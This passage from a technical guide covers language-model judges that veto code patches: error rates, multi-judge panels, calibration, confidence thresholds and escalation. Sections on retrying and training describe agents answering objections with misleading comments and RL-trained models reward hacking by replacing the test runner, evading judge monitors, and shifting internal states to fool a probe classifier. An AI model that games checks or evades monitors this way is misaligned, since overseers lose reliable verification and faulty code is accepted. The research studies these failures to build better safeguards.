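Li tested two possible explanations and found support for neither. The first was that failed patches look convincing when they come close to a solution, which should happen more on issues that other agents solve. But judges' acceptance of failed patches was 38 to 48 points lower on issues that all the other agents solved than on issues that none of them solved. The second was that stronger agents describe their work more persuasively. In a randomised experiment on 100 issues, Li added the agent's closing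 message to the judge's prompt. Acceptance of failed patches changed by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, depending on the judge, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. Stronger agents may make subtler mistakes, but these data can't confirm that.

If the pattern also holds for faulty patches that pass their tests, upgrading the agent weakens a veto because a smaller share of the passing candidates is faulty and the judge misses more of the remaining faults. If a stronger agent halved the faulty share in the first worked case, while *m* rose from 40% to 60% and *r* fell from 22% to 18%, the veto precision would drop from 25% to about 11%.

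### When judges reject patches that passed

One part of Li's study comes close to testing a veto. Li took 175 patches, up to five per agent, that had passed their tests but had been rejected by at least two of the three judges. Another model, GPT-5.5, then reviewed each patch. The model received the issue, the maintainers' patch, their changes to the tests and a list of the tests that had to pass, but not the test result or the judges' verdicts. It reviewed three other groups of patches in the same way.

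| Test result | Judges' verdicts | Patches reviewed | Reviewer disagreed with the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Majority rejected | 175 | 86 (49.1%) |
| Passed | All accepted | 70 | 2 (2.9%) |
| Failed | Majority accepted | 175 | 41 (23.4%) |
| Failed | All rejected | 69 | 2 (2.9%) |

If the reviewer was right, about half of the majority's vetoes were justified. Among patches that passed their tests, those that most judges rejected were also about 17 times as likely to be faulty as those that all three accepted. The judges' verdicts would then provide a lot of information that the tests do not.

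However, the 49% estimate of veto precision comes from a reviewer that is also a language model and may make the same mistakes as the judges. If it invents the same unstated requirements, it will confirm their false rejections. It also saw the maintainers' patch, and a model shown one correct solution can wrongly fault a different one, as happened with the uncorrected rubrics in Google's study. Li prepared all 489 reviewed patches for a blind check by two people, but neither had labelled any when the paper appeared.

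Li took up to five patches from each agent, so the 49% does not reflect the mix of patches in any real project. The results also do not give *m*, because the reviewer saw no passing patches that exactly one judge had rejected.

The reviewer considered 41 of the failed patches correct, so some of the judges' apparent misses may not have been misses. For 18 of them, the reviewer noted that the tests might require something more specific than the issue did. Adjusting for likely label errors lowers the judges' average acceptance of failed patches by only 2 to 4 points, and the correlation with agent strength barely changes. Under a veto rule, all 41 patches would stay rejected.

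### Error rates from an older agent

A team that has measured its judge's error rates on one agent would like to keep using them after an upgrade. Li tested whether this works on 20 pairs of related versions, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Let *a* be the share of the old agent's failed patches that the judge accepted, and *b* the share of its successful patches that the judge accepted. If both shares stay the same for the new agent, the new agent's true success rate follows from the share of its patches that the judge accepts:

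```
estimated success rate = (share accepted − a) / (b − a)
```

Suppose *a* is 60% and *b* is 90%. The new agent succeeds on 70% of tasks, but the judge accepts 68% of its failures and 92% of its successes, so it accepts 84.8% of the new agent's patches. The formula gives a success rate of (84.8 − 60) / 30, or 82.7%, which is almost 13 points too high. The changed error rates raised the share accepted by only 3.8 points, but dividing by 0.3 more than tripled that difference.

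In Li's data, this correction made the comparison between versions worse in 59 of 60 cases (20 pairs with three judges each), raising the average error from 3.8 points to 19.5. The difference between *a* and *b* was typically only 19 to 38 points, so the formula magnified small changes in the error rates three to five times. Sampling noise accounts for part of the increase. In simulations with a judge whose errors did not depend on the agent, the correction still multiplied the average error by 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data. The correction raised the error less for Claude Opus 5.5 on the patches it judged before the outage, from 3.5 points to 5.2.

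Uncorrected verdicts can also mislead. Switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a high-effort setting with a newer scaffold lowered the share of tasks resolved by 0.4 points according to the tests, but raised it by 9.6 points according to GPT-6 Sol's verdicts.

Some teams monitor a judge by periodically having it rescore a fixed set of labelled patches. This detects changes in the judge but not in the agent, because the patches stay the same. After an agent upgrade, a team has to label a fresh random sample of the new agent's passing candidates to find the new values of *r* and *m*.

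### A habit the reward ignored

A judge can also seem biased against one agent because it enforces a rule that the reference label leaves out. Li found an example in tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and edits a company's database. The agent earns the reward if the database ends up in the right state. On the retail tasks, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the reward in 71% of attempts and one using GPT-4o in 62%. GPT-6 Sol's verdicts instead put the GPT-4o agent 17.8 points ahead.

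The company's written policy forbids an agent from using a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. The Claude agent did this about seven times per successful retail conversation, and the GPT-4o agent did it about once every two successful conversations. The reward does not account for these violations, but Li prompted the judges to check whether the agent had followed the policy.

GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of the Claude agent's successful conversations and mentioned this rule in 32% of them, or about 111. It also rejected 236 of the GPT-4o agent's successes, but never for this reason. The 111 rejections nearly equal the difference of 114 between the two totals. They were justified, because the agent had broken a written rule, but they made GPT-6 Sol's verdicts a poor predictor of which agent would earn the reward. The other three judges were given the same policy and still ranked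 the Claude agent higher.

Something similar could happen in code review if a project's contributor guide contains a rule that no test checks. A new agent that habitually breaks the rule would cause a jump in vetoes, even if its code works as well as the previous agent's.

### Several judges with a veto

If one judge misses too many faults, a project can use several. Suppose three judges each have an *r* of 10% and an *m* of 40%, and their errors are independent. The result depends on how many must object to veto a candidate.

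| Objections needed for a veto | False rejections | Missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| One judge working alone | 10% | 40% |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 6.4% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 35.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 78.4% |

If any judge may veto, a fault gets through only when all three miss it, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. But a correct candidate must then pass all three judges, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so 27.1% of correct candidates are rejected. A majority vote reduces both error rates compared with a single judge, but mainly reduces false rejections. The best rule depends on how harmful each type of error is.

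Real judges tend to miss the same faults. Suppose that no judge can detect 30% of faults, and that each judge independently misses one in seven of the rest. Each judge alone still misses 40%. If any of the three may veto, the panel misses 30.2% of faults, instead of the 6.4% it would miss if all their misses were independent. It could still reject 27.1% of correct candidates, because judges that miss the same faults may wrongly reject different candidates. The extra judges would then add just as many false rejections but catch few extra faults.

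### How much judges' errors overlap

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap outside programming. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 questions had answers from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common answer as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

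```
effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)
```

For nine judges with a correlation of 0.39, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. Three judges would be equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.6 at this correlation.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of questions and its best member on 71.8%, while independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. On the 319 questions where all the judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

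Choosing judges from different developers helped little. The correlation between models' errors averaged 0.39 for models from different developers and about 0.44 for models from the same one. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors overlap slightly more. Some questions were ambiguous even to people, but the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli warns that the overlap may differ in code review.

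Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested panels of model judges in which any member could veto the code. Six open models each wrote one query for each of 82 requests in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The same six models then judged all 492 queries, in every possible panel of one to six members. A query counted as correct if it gave the same results as a human-written one on ten different databases.

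Some judges working alone accepted nearly all correct queries but also more than 60% of wrong ones. If their errors were independent, two such judges would both accept about 36% of wrong queries, and three would all accept about 22%. But the best pairs and trios accepted somewhat less than 60%, only slightly better than the best single judges. Panels of four or five accepted few wrong queries but rejected more correct ones.

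Which models were on a panel mattered, as well as how many. Panels that included the two strongest models were often among the best, while adding a weak model tended to make a panel worse. One of the weaker models, CodeLlama 34B, could not tell its own correct queries from its wrong ones. The figures for wrong queries are uncertain because most of the six models wrote few of them.

A panel of judges can also reject work when more than one judge but fewer than half object. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty programs by school students. Most of the judges recognised over 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. A "minority veto", which rejected feedback if at least four judges objected, caught 30.9% and kept 95.5% of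 the valid feedback.

If 14 independent judges each caught a quarter of the invalid feedback, lowering the requirement from seven objections to four would raise the share caught from about 4% to 48%. The share actually rose from 19% to 31%. Many judges recognised the same obvious errors, so requiring seven objections caught more than it would have with independent judges. Few judges noticed the other errors, so lowering the requirement to four helped less. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues also needed human labels to find that four worked best. The judges date from 2025 or earlier and assessed feedback on code, not code itself. Even so, requiring fewer objections would help a code panel only if some members noticed faults that the others missed.

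Panels of judges work better when their members err in opposite directions. In the customer-service tasks, GPT-6 Sol favoured one of the two agents and the rest of the judges favoured the other. Requiring three of four judges to accept reduced the error in comparing the agents to 0.5 points in retail. On the coding patches, all three judges were too lenient towards the stronger agents, and a majority vote had an average error of 4.3 points in comparing versions, slightly worse than the 3.8 points for single judges.

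### When the author and the judge are similar models

The model that wrote the code may also share a judge's blind spots. If that model misunderstands a requirement, a judge with similar training may misunderstand it in the same way. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reviews evidence for this, including a study in which the errors of model-written program checks were tightly clustered while people's errors were widely spread. It also notes that none of the studies it reviewed directly tested the simplest arrangement, in which one model writes the code and another reviews it with no outside check, by counting the faults that both miss.

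*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides some related evidence. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, of which ten were code and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by Opus 4.6, each in a new session, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Opus 4.6 and one by another developer's model found 56.7%.

The difference may come from the second model's ability rather than its independence. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer in the study. A lightweight outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the author's own model. Findings from different models still overlapped less (37% to 46%) than findings from two sessions of the same model (52%). Song counted the planted errors that reviewers found, not their verdicts, so these results don't show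 how many correct candidates the extra reviewer would veto.

A team choosing a second judge should therefore look first for a strong model, and then for one from a different developer than the first judge's. It should also run both judges on its own candidates that pass their tests, and count the faults that only the second judge catches and the correct candidates that only the second judge rejects.

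### Retrying after an objection

An agent that receives the judge's objection can fix the fault or try to answer the objection without fixing it. Suppose the judge vetoes Candidate A, the shop function that ignores ties, because the code never uses the order number. The agent could sort by order number within each day, which fixes the fault, or just add a comment claiming that Python's sort already handles ties. Neither test contains a tie, so both revisions pass, and the judge will catch the second only if it doesn't believe the comment.

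If an agent keeps revising until the judge accepts, the process favours versions whose faults the judge can't see, even if the agent doesn't intend to mislead anyone. This is partly why PROCTOR limits retries. When Li submitted the same patches to the same judges again, about one verdict in ten changed, so an agent could sometimes get a vetoed patch accepted by resubmitting it unchanged. A program can prevent this by storing each verdict and reusing it for any identical patch.

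Asking a judge to look again in the same session doesn't help much either. In an earlier experiment that Song describes, a second round of review produced 62% more false alarms and found no more real errors. To check whether retries let faulty code through, a team can have a developer compare a sample of candidates accepted on the first attempt with a sample accepted after a veto. If the second sample contains more faults, the retries are getting faulty code past the judge.

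### Training against a judge

After a retry, the agent itself is unchanged and starts the next task as before. Training changes the model, so whatever it learns about satisfying the judge carries over to later tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. To include a judge, developers can subtract a penalty when it objects:

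```
reward = test score − penalty × judge's objection
```

This expresses the veto rule numerically, since an answer gets full reward only if it passes the tests and the judge doesn't object. A model can get more reward by writing better code or by writing faulty code that the judge doesn't recognise. If the judge consistently misses a kind of fault, answers with that fault score well and become more common. An *m* measured before training will then be too low, because the model now produces more of the faults that the judge misses.

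Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, observed this with a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medium and hard programming problems. A loophole in their setup let an answer replace the function that ran the tests, so wrong code passed. They used a much larger model, Qwen3 235B, as the judge and subtracted a penalty whenever the judge detected cheating.

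Most of the ten training runs with the judge still ended in cheating, and the model's real programming ability improved only slightly. Cheating answers also looked more respectable. In runs with the judge, 29% of them had a block of explanation after the code, compared with 5% in runs without a judge. Such features were very weakly related to the judge's mistakes (correlations of about −0.03), so no single trick explains how the model got past the judge. Li's experiment had found no effect from showing judges an agent's closing message, but its agents had not been trained against its judges.

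The judge's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training. Wong and colleagues also simulated judges by flipping some of the true labels at random, which produces mistakes with no pattern for the model to learn. Simulated judges with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as the real judge or better, even when the real judge had been at least as accurate before training.

The rewards help explain when cheating spreads. An answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and half a point for code that compiled. With a 90% accurate simulated judge, cheating earned 0.8 points on average. An honest attempt earned about 1.25, because the model solved only about 35% of the problems honestly. The 0.8 average fits a penalty that cancels the 3 points whenever the judge catches the cheating. If the penalty works that way, cheating earns more than honest work once the judge misses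 over a quarter of the cheating. Easier problems raise the reward for honest work, and Wong and colleagues found less cheating when they included some. More capable judges lost less accuracy during training.

*Steering RL Training*, a December 2025 forerunner of this study, fits the same arithmetic. It used a similar loophole, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. The judge was 67% accurate on test data and about 50% accurate during training, but it still caught roughly 85% to 95% of the cheating. Most of its mistakes were rejections of honest answers. Penalizing the answers it flagged gave some protection against cheating, but the model being trained learned less about programming than with more accurate monitors. These results are less certain than the later ones because each setup had only three runs. They suggest that a judge used in training has to miss few faults, and that its false rejections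 hold back learning.

Other monitors have had better results. *HACKTRACE* (2026) describes a training penalty based on a small classifier that reads the model's internal states instead of its text. Under a prompt that made cheating likely, 95.9% of the passing answers from a 14-billion-parameter model were cheats after ordinary training, compared with 4.0% after training with a strong penalty. A simpler monitor based on the words in the answers failed because the model changed its wording. Even with the penalty, only 16% to 17% of an 8-billion-parameter model's attempts passed honestly and also passed hidden tests, up from 3% to 6% without it. A GPT-5.4 judge decided which passing answers were cheats, so these figures depend on its accuracy.

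Models can also evade classifiers of this kind. When Wong and colleagues used one as the monitor, the model first exploited the classifier's existing mistakes and later changed its internal states in ways that lowered the classifier's score.

A judge's score can also improve training when the environment has no such obvious loophole. *SWE-RM* (2025) describes a reward that combines test results with a score from a model trained to assess patches. An agent trained on the combined reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 51.8% for one trained on test results alone. It also solved 1.5 to 2.5 points more on four other sets of tasks. Tests give only a pass or a fail, while the score can show that one failed patch is closer to a solution than another. An agent trained on the score alone improved faster at first but did worse later, probably because the score was sometimes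 wrong. The benchmarks use tests to measure success, so the improvement doesn't show whether the agent's passing patches contained fewer hidden faults.

A project that trains an agent against a judge should use something else to decide which code to accept, preferably hidden tests or human review. Training gives the agent many chances to learn which faults that judge misses. A judge from another developer is a weaker safeguard because it may well miss some of the same faults.

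## Confidence thresholds and abstention

Some judges report a confidence level with each verdict, so a project can act only on high-confidence objections. The benefit depends on how well the reported confidence matches the judge's accuracy and on what the project does when confidence is low.

### The gated rule

Let τ (the Greek letter tau) be the confidence threshold. Under a *gated* veto rule, a rejection counts as a veto only if the judge's confidence is at least τ. Otherwise the test result stands:

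```
accept = T AND NOT (judge says "faulty" AND confidence ≥ τ)
```

Suppose the judge rejects Candidate A, the shop function that ignores ties, with confidence 0.95, and rejects the correct Candidate B with confidence 0.70. If τ is 0.9, the rule vetoes Candidate A and accepts Candidate B.

Raising τ can only remove vetoes, because every rejection that reaches a higher threshold also reaches a lower one. This is the same kind of subset argument as in Xu's monotonic veto lemma. As τ rises, *r* never rises and *m* never falls. Once τ is above every confidence the judge reports, no vetoes remain and the project relies on tests alone.

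Raising the confidence threshold usually increases veto precision, but not always. If a judge gives its highest confidence scores to vetoes based on requirements it invented, a higher threshold removes the correct vetoes first.

### What happens to uncertain cases

A project can also send uncertain cases to a person or a stronger judge, or block them. The next table compares these policies using the first worked case, where 890 correct and 110 faulty candidates pass the tests and the judge rejects 196 of the correct ones and 66 of the faulty ones.

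Suppose the judge is confident about 45 of its wrong rejections and 45 of its right ones, and unsure about 73 of the candidates it approves, of which 54 are correct and 19 are faulty. Suppose also that a human reviewer never makes a mistake.

| Policy | Correct candidates rejected | Faulty candidates accepted | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every rejection, with no threshold | 196 | 44 | 0 |
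| Let the test result stand in uncertain cases | 45 | 65 | 0 |
| Send uncertain cases to a person | 45 | 25 | 245 |
| Block uncertain cases | 250 | 25 | 0 |

The gated rule raises the veto precision from 25% to 50% but accepts 21 more faulty candidates. Blocking uncertain cases stops as many faults as the reviewer does, but it rejects 28% of the correct code. A team that can't do 245 reviews could send only the 172 uncertain rejections to a person. It would still reject just 45 correct candidates and accept 44 faulty ones, the same number as with no threshold.

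Under a blocking policy, raising the confidence threshold rejects more candidates, whereas under the gated rule it rejects fewer. Cambronero and colleagues' strictest setting at Google worked as a blocking policy and rejected most of the successful patches.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Let *q* be the probability that a passing candidate is faulty, given everything the judge has seen. If the judge is 70% sure the candidate is correct, *q* is 30%. As before, *C_A* is the loss from accepting a faulty candidate and *C_R* is the loss from rejecting a correct one.

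Accepting the candidate has an expected cost of *q* × *C_A*, and vetoing it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *C_R*. The veto is cheaper if

```
q > C_R / (C_A + C_R)
```

Earlier, this fraction was the minimum veto precision, averaged over all vetoes, for a worthwhile veto. Here it applies to each candidate separately. If accepting a fault is four times as harmful as losing a correct change, the threshold is 20%. The judge in the example has a veto precision of 25% overall, so acting on all its rejections brings a net gain. But only 21 of its 172 uncertain rejections (12%) are right, and dropping them raises the net gain per 1,000 candidates from 68 to 135, in units of *C_R*.

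When accepting a fault does more harm than losing good work, the threshold is below 50%. At the 20% threshold in the example, a project should veto a candidate with a *q* of 30%, even though the candidate is probably fine by the judge's estimate. A program can apply such a threshold only if it reads the judge's probability, not just its yes or no.

Now suppose a person can settle any case at a cost of *H*. Review is the cheapest option when *H* is below both expected costs, which divides the candidates into three ranges:

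```
accept if   q < H / C_A
review if   H / C_A < q < 1 − H / C_R
veto if     q > 1 − H / C_R
```

If accepting a faulty change wastes ten hours of work, vetoing a correct one wastes two hours and a review takes half an hour, the project should accept candidates with less than a 5% chance of being faulty, veto those above 75% and review the rest. If a review took longer than 100 minutes, no candidate would be worth reviewing. Reviewer mistakes also narrow the range of candidates worth reviewing, because the expected time lost to them adds to *H*, the time attributed to each review.

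This is a version of Chow's rule. C. K. Chow's 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* analysed pattern-recognition systems that may decline to classify a case. Xu traces the idea to Chow's 1957 work on recognising printed characters. If both kinds of error have a loss of 1, a system following the rule declines whenever the more likely answer has a probability below 1 − *H*.

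### Calibration

These formulas work only if *q* is accurate. A judge is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 20% of the candidates it gives a 20% chance of being faulty should be faulty. Researchers often measure the mismatch by grouping verdicts by confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. This average is called the *expected calibration error*.

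To be useful, a judge must rank faulty candidates above correct ones as well as be calibrated. If 11% of passing candidates are faulty, a judge that gives every candidate a *q* of 11% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the team choose which candidates to veto. A common measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty candidate gets a higher *q* than a randomly chosen correct one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

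A judge calibrated on one set of code can be badly calibrated on another. Suppose it is calibrated on programs of which half are faulty, and it gives a candidate a *q* of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1 that the candidate is faulty. If only 11% of a project's passing candidates are faulty, and the judge's scores for correct and faulty code are distributed as before, those odds must be multiplied by 11/89. The true probability is then about 33%, so a team that vetoed such candidates would reject about two correct programs for every faulty one.

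*SWE-RM* shows that a judge's calibration depends on the amount and mix of its training data. The judge reads the record of an agent's work and answers YES or NO, and its score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. Its calibration error was 0.481 after training on 500 examples, about seven times the error after training on 100,000. On one agent's work, the error was 0.080 when the training data had two successful attempts for every failed one, and 0.349 when it had one successful attempt for every eight failed ones.

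The researchers aimed for good calibration but did not include it in the training loss. They measured it after each experiment and used the results to choose their training data. The finished model had calibration errors of 0.047 to 0.080 on three agents' work, compared with 0.118 to 0.283 for two earlier models.

Two early versions of the judge were about equally good at picking the best of several patches, but one was three times better calibrated and separated good attempts from bad ones more clearly. When the researchers used each version as the reward for training an agent, the better-calibrated one produced steady improvement and the other made the training collapse. On a separate benchmark, an agent trained on a poorly calibrated score solved 12.0% of tasks, compared with 20.4% for one trained on the better score.

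SWE-RM was trained to predict whether a patch passes its tests, but a team using a veto rule already knows the result. The model's calibration figures cover passing and failing patches together, so the team would have to measure calibration again on passing patches alone.

A team can try to correct a judge's probabilities after training. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested *temperature scaling*, which uses a single setting to move all of a model's probabilities towards or away from certainty. They applied it to JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. Fitted on a small sample, the correction improved the probabilities on new cases for one of three tasks and made them worse for the other two. The best setting also differed between tasks, because JEV was underconfident on one and overconfident on the others.

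### Stated confidence, label probabilities and agreement

A judge can output its confidence in words or numbers. A program can instead read the *label probability*, which is the probability that the model assigned to the verdict it wrote. The program can also run the same judge several times, or run several judges, and count how many verdicts agree.

A judge's confidence can be almost useless when it is stated in words. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 recordings of AI agents attempting tasks on a phone, each labelled by people as a success or a failure. One judging method asked the model to rate its confidence as high, medium or low. With each of five underlying models, 95% to 100% of the verdicts came with high confidence and none with low, although 9% to 15% of the verdicts were wrong.

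Numerical probabilities can work better, depending on the model. Li and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to state a probability for each label. On three sets of questions, these probabilities ranked its correct verdicts above its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.91. Gemini 3.1 Pro's probabilities were less useful. On two of the sets, it stated a confidence of at least 0.9 for 53% and 68% of its errors, compared with 41% and 25% for GPT-6 Astra.

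Label probabilities stop being useful if the judge reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. Xu examined 279 answers from one model that wrote out its reasoning first, and the chosen verdict never had a probability below 0.99998. In the 57 cases where the model wrongly gave a firm answer on conflicting evidence, the correct label was not among the twenty most likely next tokens. The written reasoning had already determined the verdict before the model gave it.

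Mahmud found that having code judges reason before giving a verdict cut false rejections by more than half for some models, but the probability a judge assigns to its verdict label is no longer informative once it has reasoned. A team that wants both fewer false rejections and a useful confidence score could take the verdict from the reasoning judge and the confidence from another source, such as a second model.

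Asking the same judge again gives only a coarse measure of its confidence because its answers rarely change. When Wang and colleagues ran one judge three times on 100 of the phone attempts, the verdict changed on six attempts with one model and four with another. JEV changed none of its decisions in 96 repeated requests. A verdict that changes is worth checking, but most wrong verdicts stay the same.

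Agreement among different judging methods was much more informative. Wang and colleagues ran six methods on the same model and counted how many judged an attempt successful. This count had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 for predicting success. With GPT-5 mini, requiring three votes for success gave a precision of 90.0% and a recall of 93.3%, while requiring five gave 95.1% and 67.4%. Moving from three votes to five cut the share of failures accepted from about 12% to 4%, but raised the share of successes rejected from 7% to 33%.

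A judge that checks a list of requirements already produces a score of this kind. One of the six methods split each task into necessary steps and accepted an attempt only if every step was complete. With GPT-5 mini, it rejected 36% of successful attempts. Accepting attempts with at least 80% of the steps complete lowered this to 23% and raised overall accuracy from 78.1% to 81.2%, although the method then accepted more failed attempts. A team using a rubric for code could likewise accept code that misses one requirement, at least if that requirement is not essential.

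### Small models as code judges

In *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) measured thresholds directly on code. They had five small models write solutions to 722 Java exercises and labeled each solution by running the tests. They then trained several models with at most four billion parameters to read a requirement and a solution and answer 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. Each model's confidence was the probability it assigned to that label, which it output without reasoning first.

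Training made the judges stricter. Llama 3.2 3B went from accepting 48% of incorrect solutions to 8%, and Gemma 3 4B went from 78% to 15%, but both also rejected more correct solutions. The researchers read 223 incorrect solutions that the best judge had accepted and found that it had overlooked an error in the algorithm in 60% of them and a missing check for an absent value in 11%.

On 5,641 new solutions, the verdicts above a threshold became more precise as the threshold rose, but the judges also left more cases undecided.

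| Judge | Solutions left undecided at a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25% |

At this threshold, over 80% of Llama's "correct" verdicts and about 90% of its "incorrect" verdicts agreed with the tests. Qwen is undecided much less often at the same threshold, because some models give high probabilities to nearly everything. A team that replaces its judge therefore can't keep the old threshold. Crupi and colleagues suggest using such a model to flag newly committed code only when it gives a high-confidence "incorrect" verdict, which is the gated rule in advisory mode.

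The 90% accuracy of confident rejections would be much lower under a veto rule. About 70% of the solutions in this experiment were incorrect, so random rejections would have been right about 70% of the time. If 11% of passing candidates were faulty and the judge's error rates stayed the same, only about a third of its confident rejections would be right.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

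A stronger model can review uncertain cases at a lower cost than a person. Li and colleagues tested this arrangement with JEV as the first judge and GPT-6 Astra as the second. JEV cost about $0.04 per 1,000 judgements and GPT-6 about $12. JEV judged each pair of answers in both orders, and the program averaged the two results. If the confidence reached the threshold, JEV's verdict was final. Otherwise, GPT-6 judged the pair without seeing JEV's verdict.

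The first two rows of the next table cover pairs judged at a threshold of 0.9, which the researchers fixed in advance. RewardBench contains mostly ordinary preferences between two answers, and JudgeBench contains hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The last two rows come from a live test on new material, with thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, each chosen using 100 labelled pairs. PPE includes short Python exercises.

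| Pairs | JEV alone | GPT-6 alone | JEV with escalation | Share escalated | Cost compared with GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 65% | 67% |
| PPE, live (400) | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, second set, live (170) | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

Escalation kept accuracy close to GPT-6's in every row, but it saved a lot of money only where JEV was already good. On the hardest set, it saved little because nearly nine in ten pairs went to GPT-6.

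Code is likely to be among the more expensive cases. JEV and GPT-6 were both right at least 99% of the time on repaired programs whose bug was visible in the text. But JEV fell 21 points behind GPT-6 on competition problems, where a judge has to trace what the program does. Many faults that survive testing also require this kind of tracing.

Escalation also can't help when the first judge is confidently wrong. On one set of pairs, 1.5% of JEV's confident verdicts were wrong when the better answer was more elaborately written, and 7.9% were wrong when the worse answer was. A polished but faulty patch might mislead a code judge in the same way. On open-ended prose with no reference text to check against, JEV's average confidence was 0.91, but its AUROC was 0.498, no better than guessing, so no threshold is useful there.

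Escalating to a second judge also can't correct errors that both judges make. JEV got 75 of the full set of 350 JudgeBench pairs wrong, and GPT-6, the second judge, got 15 of those 75 wrong too.

### A threshold compared with targeted tests

A better test may still help more than a better threshold. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that language models wrote to simulate processes such as loan applications. The usual check is whether a program reproduces past records, but a program that passes can still give wrong answers to the what-if questions people use it for.

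Code can pass its tests and still be wrong on an input they don't cover. In a similar case, a program assumed that every applicant took exactly one day to fill in a form. It reproduced a set of records perfectly because every applicant in them had taken one day, but for an applicant who finished in one second, it gave a time about a day too late.

The researchers built Vouch, a library that runs small tests aimed at the kind of change in each question. For the loan question, it makes a different applicant take an hour longer and checks that the simulated result changes. It accepts an answer only if the program reproduces the relevant records, at least one relevant test passes and none fails. Programs written by two Claude models gave 277 wrong answers. Of these, 207 passed the records check alone, and 5 passed all of Vouch's checks. Vouch accepted an answer in 80.1% of all cases.

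The researchers compared Vouch with judges built on Claude Haiku 5.5, which gave each answer or program a confidence score from 0 to 100, and tried every threshold for those scores. On the platform that produced most of the errors, every judge had an error rate of at least 1.8% at any threshold where it trusted more than 5% of the answers. Vouch trusted 81% of that platform's answers, and none of those it trusted was wrong.

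One Haiku judge could run the program on any input, so it had at least as much opportunity to test as Vouch had. It ran the program in only 41.8% of cases and decided the rest by reading. A team that gives its judge tools should therefore track how often the judge uses them, and could require a test run before accepting a verdict.

In the same study, JEV had an AUROC of 0.63 as a judge, compared with 0.86 for a Haiku judge given the same material. Confidence that works well for choosing between chat answers may therefore work poorly for checking a program.

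Stronger judges may close the gap. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made no errors at Vouch's level of coverage, but each of its samples had at most 101 answers and at most four wrong ones. Vouch also benefited from a handwritten test for each kind of change and a fixed document layout, which a general code judge lacks. Vouch rejected 7.1% of the correct answers.

Vouch blocks an answer when it can't run a relevant test. In the study, this rule blocked 43 correct answers and no wrong ones. Vouch stopped 272 wrong answers, all because the program had failed a test or didn't match the records.

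### Judges that are allowed to be unsure

Instead of setting a threshold, a team might add "unsure" to the judge's possible answers. Xu's fact-checking study let judges answer that the evidence was conflicting or insufficient, and it suggests that they will use such an option too rarely, even when the prompt explains when to use it. The study's prompt included a list of the situations that call for "conflicting", an instruction not to pick a side in them, and three worked examples.

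Four models that Xu tested individually still gave a firm answer on 21% to 48% of claims labelled as conflicting in the dataset, and on 9% to 29% of those labelled as having insufficient evidence. When Xu replaced the detailed instructions with a plain list of the four labels, firm answers on conflicting claims rose to between 59% and 64%.

A confidence threshold didn't solve the problem. The panel of three models described earlier had an average confidence of 0.90 on its wrongly firm answers and 0.93 on its correct ones. Any threshold high enough to remove most of the wrong answers would also have removed many of the correct ones.

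Two of the judges could often recognize conflicting evidence when asked about it directly, even after giving a firm answer. In a fresh session, Xu showed each model the same claim and evidence and asked only whether the evidence pointed both ways. GPT-5.6 Terra said yes for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had given a firm answer, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. On claims where their firm answer had been right, they said yes only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. The other two models failed a check on whether the question worked for them, so Xu drew no conclusion about them.

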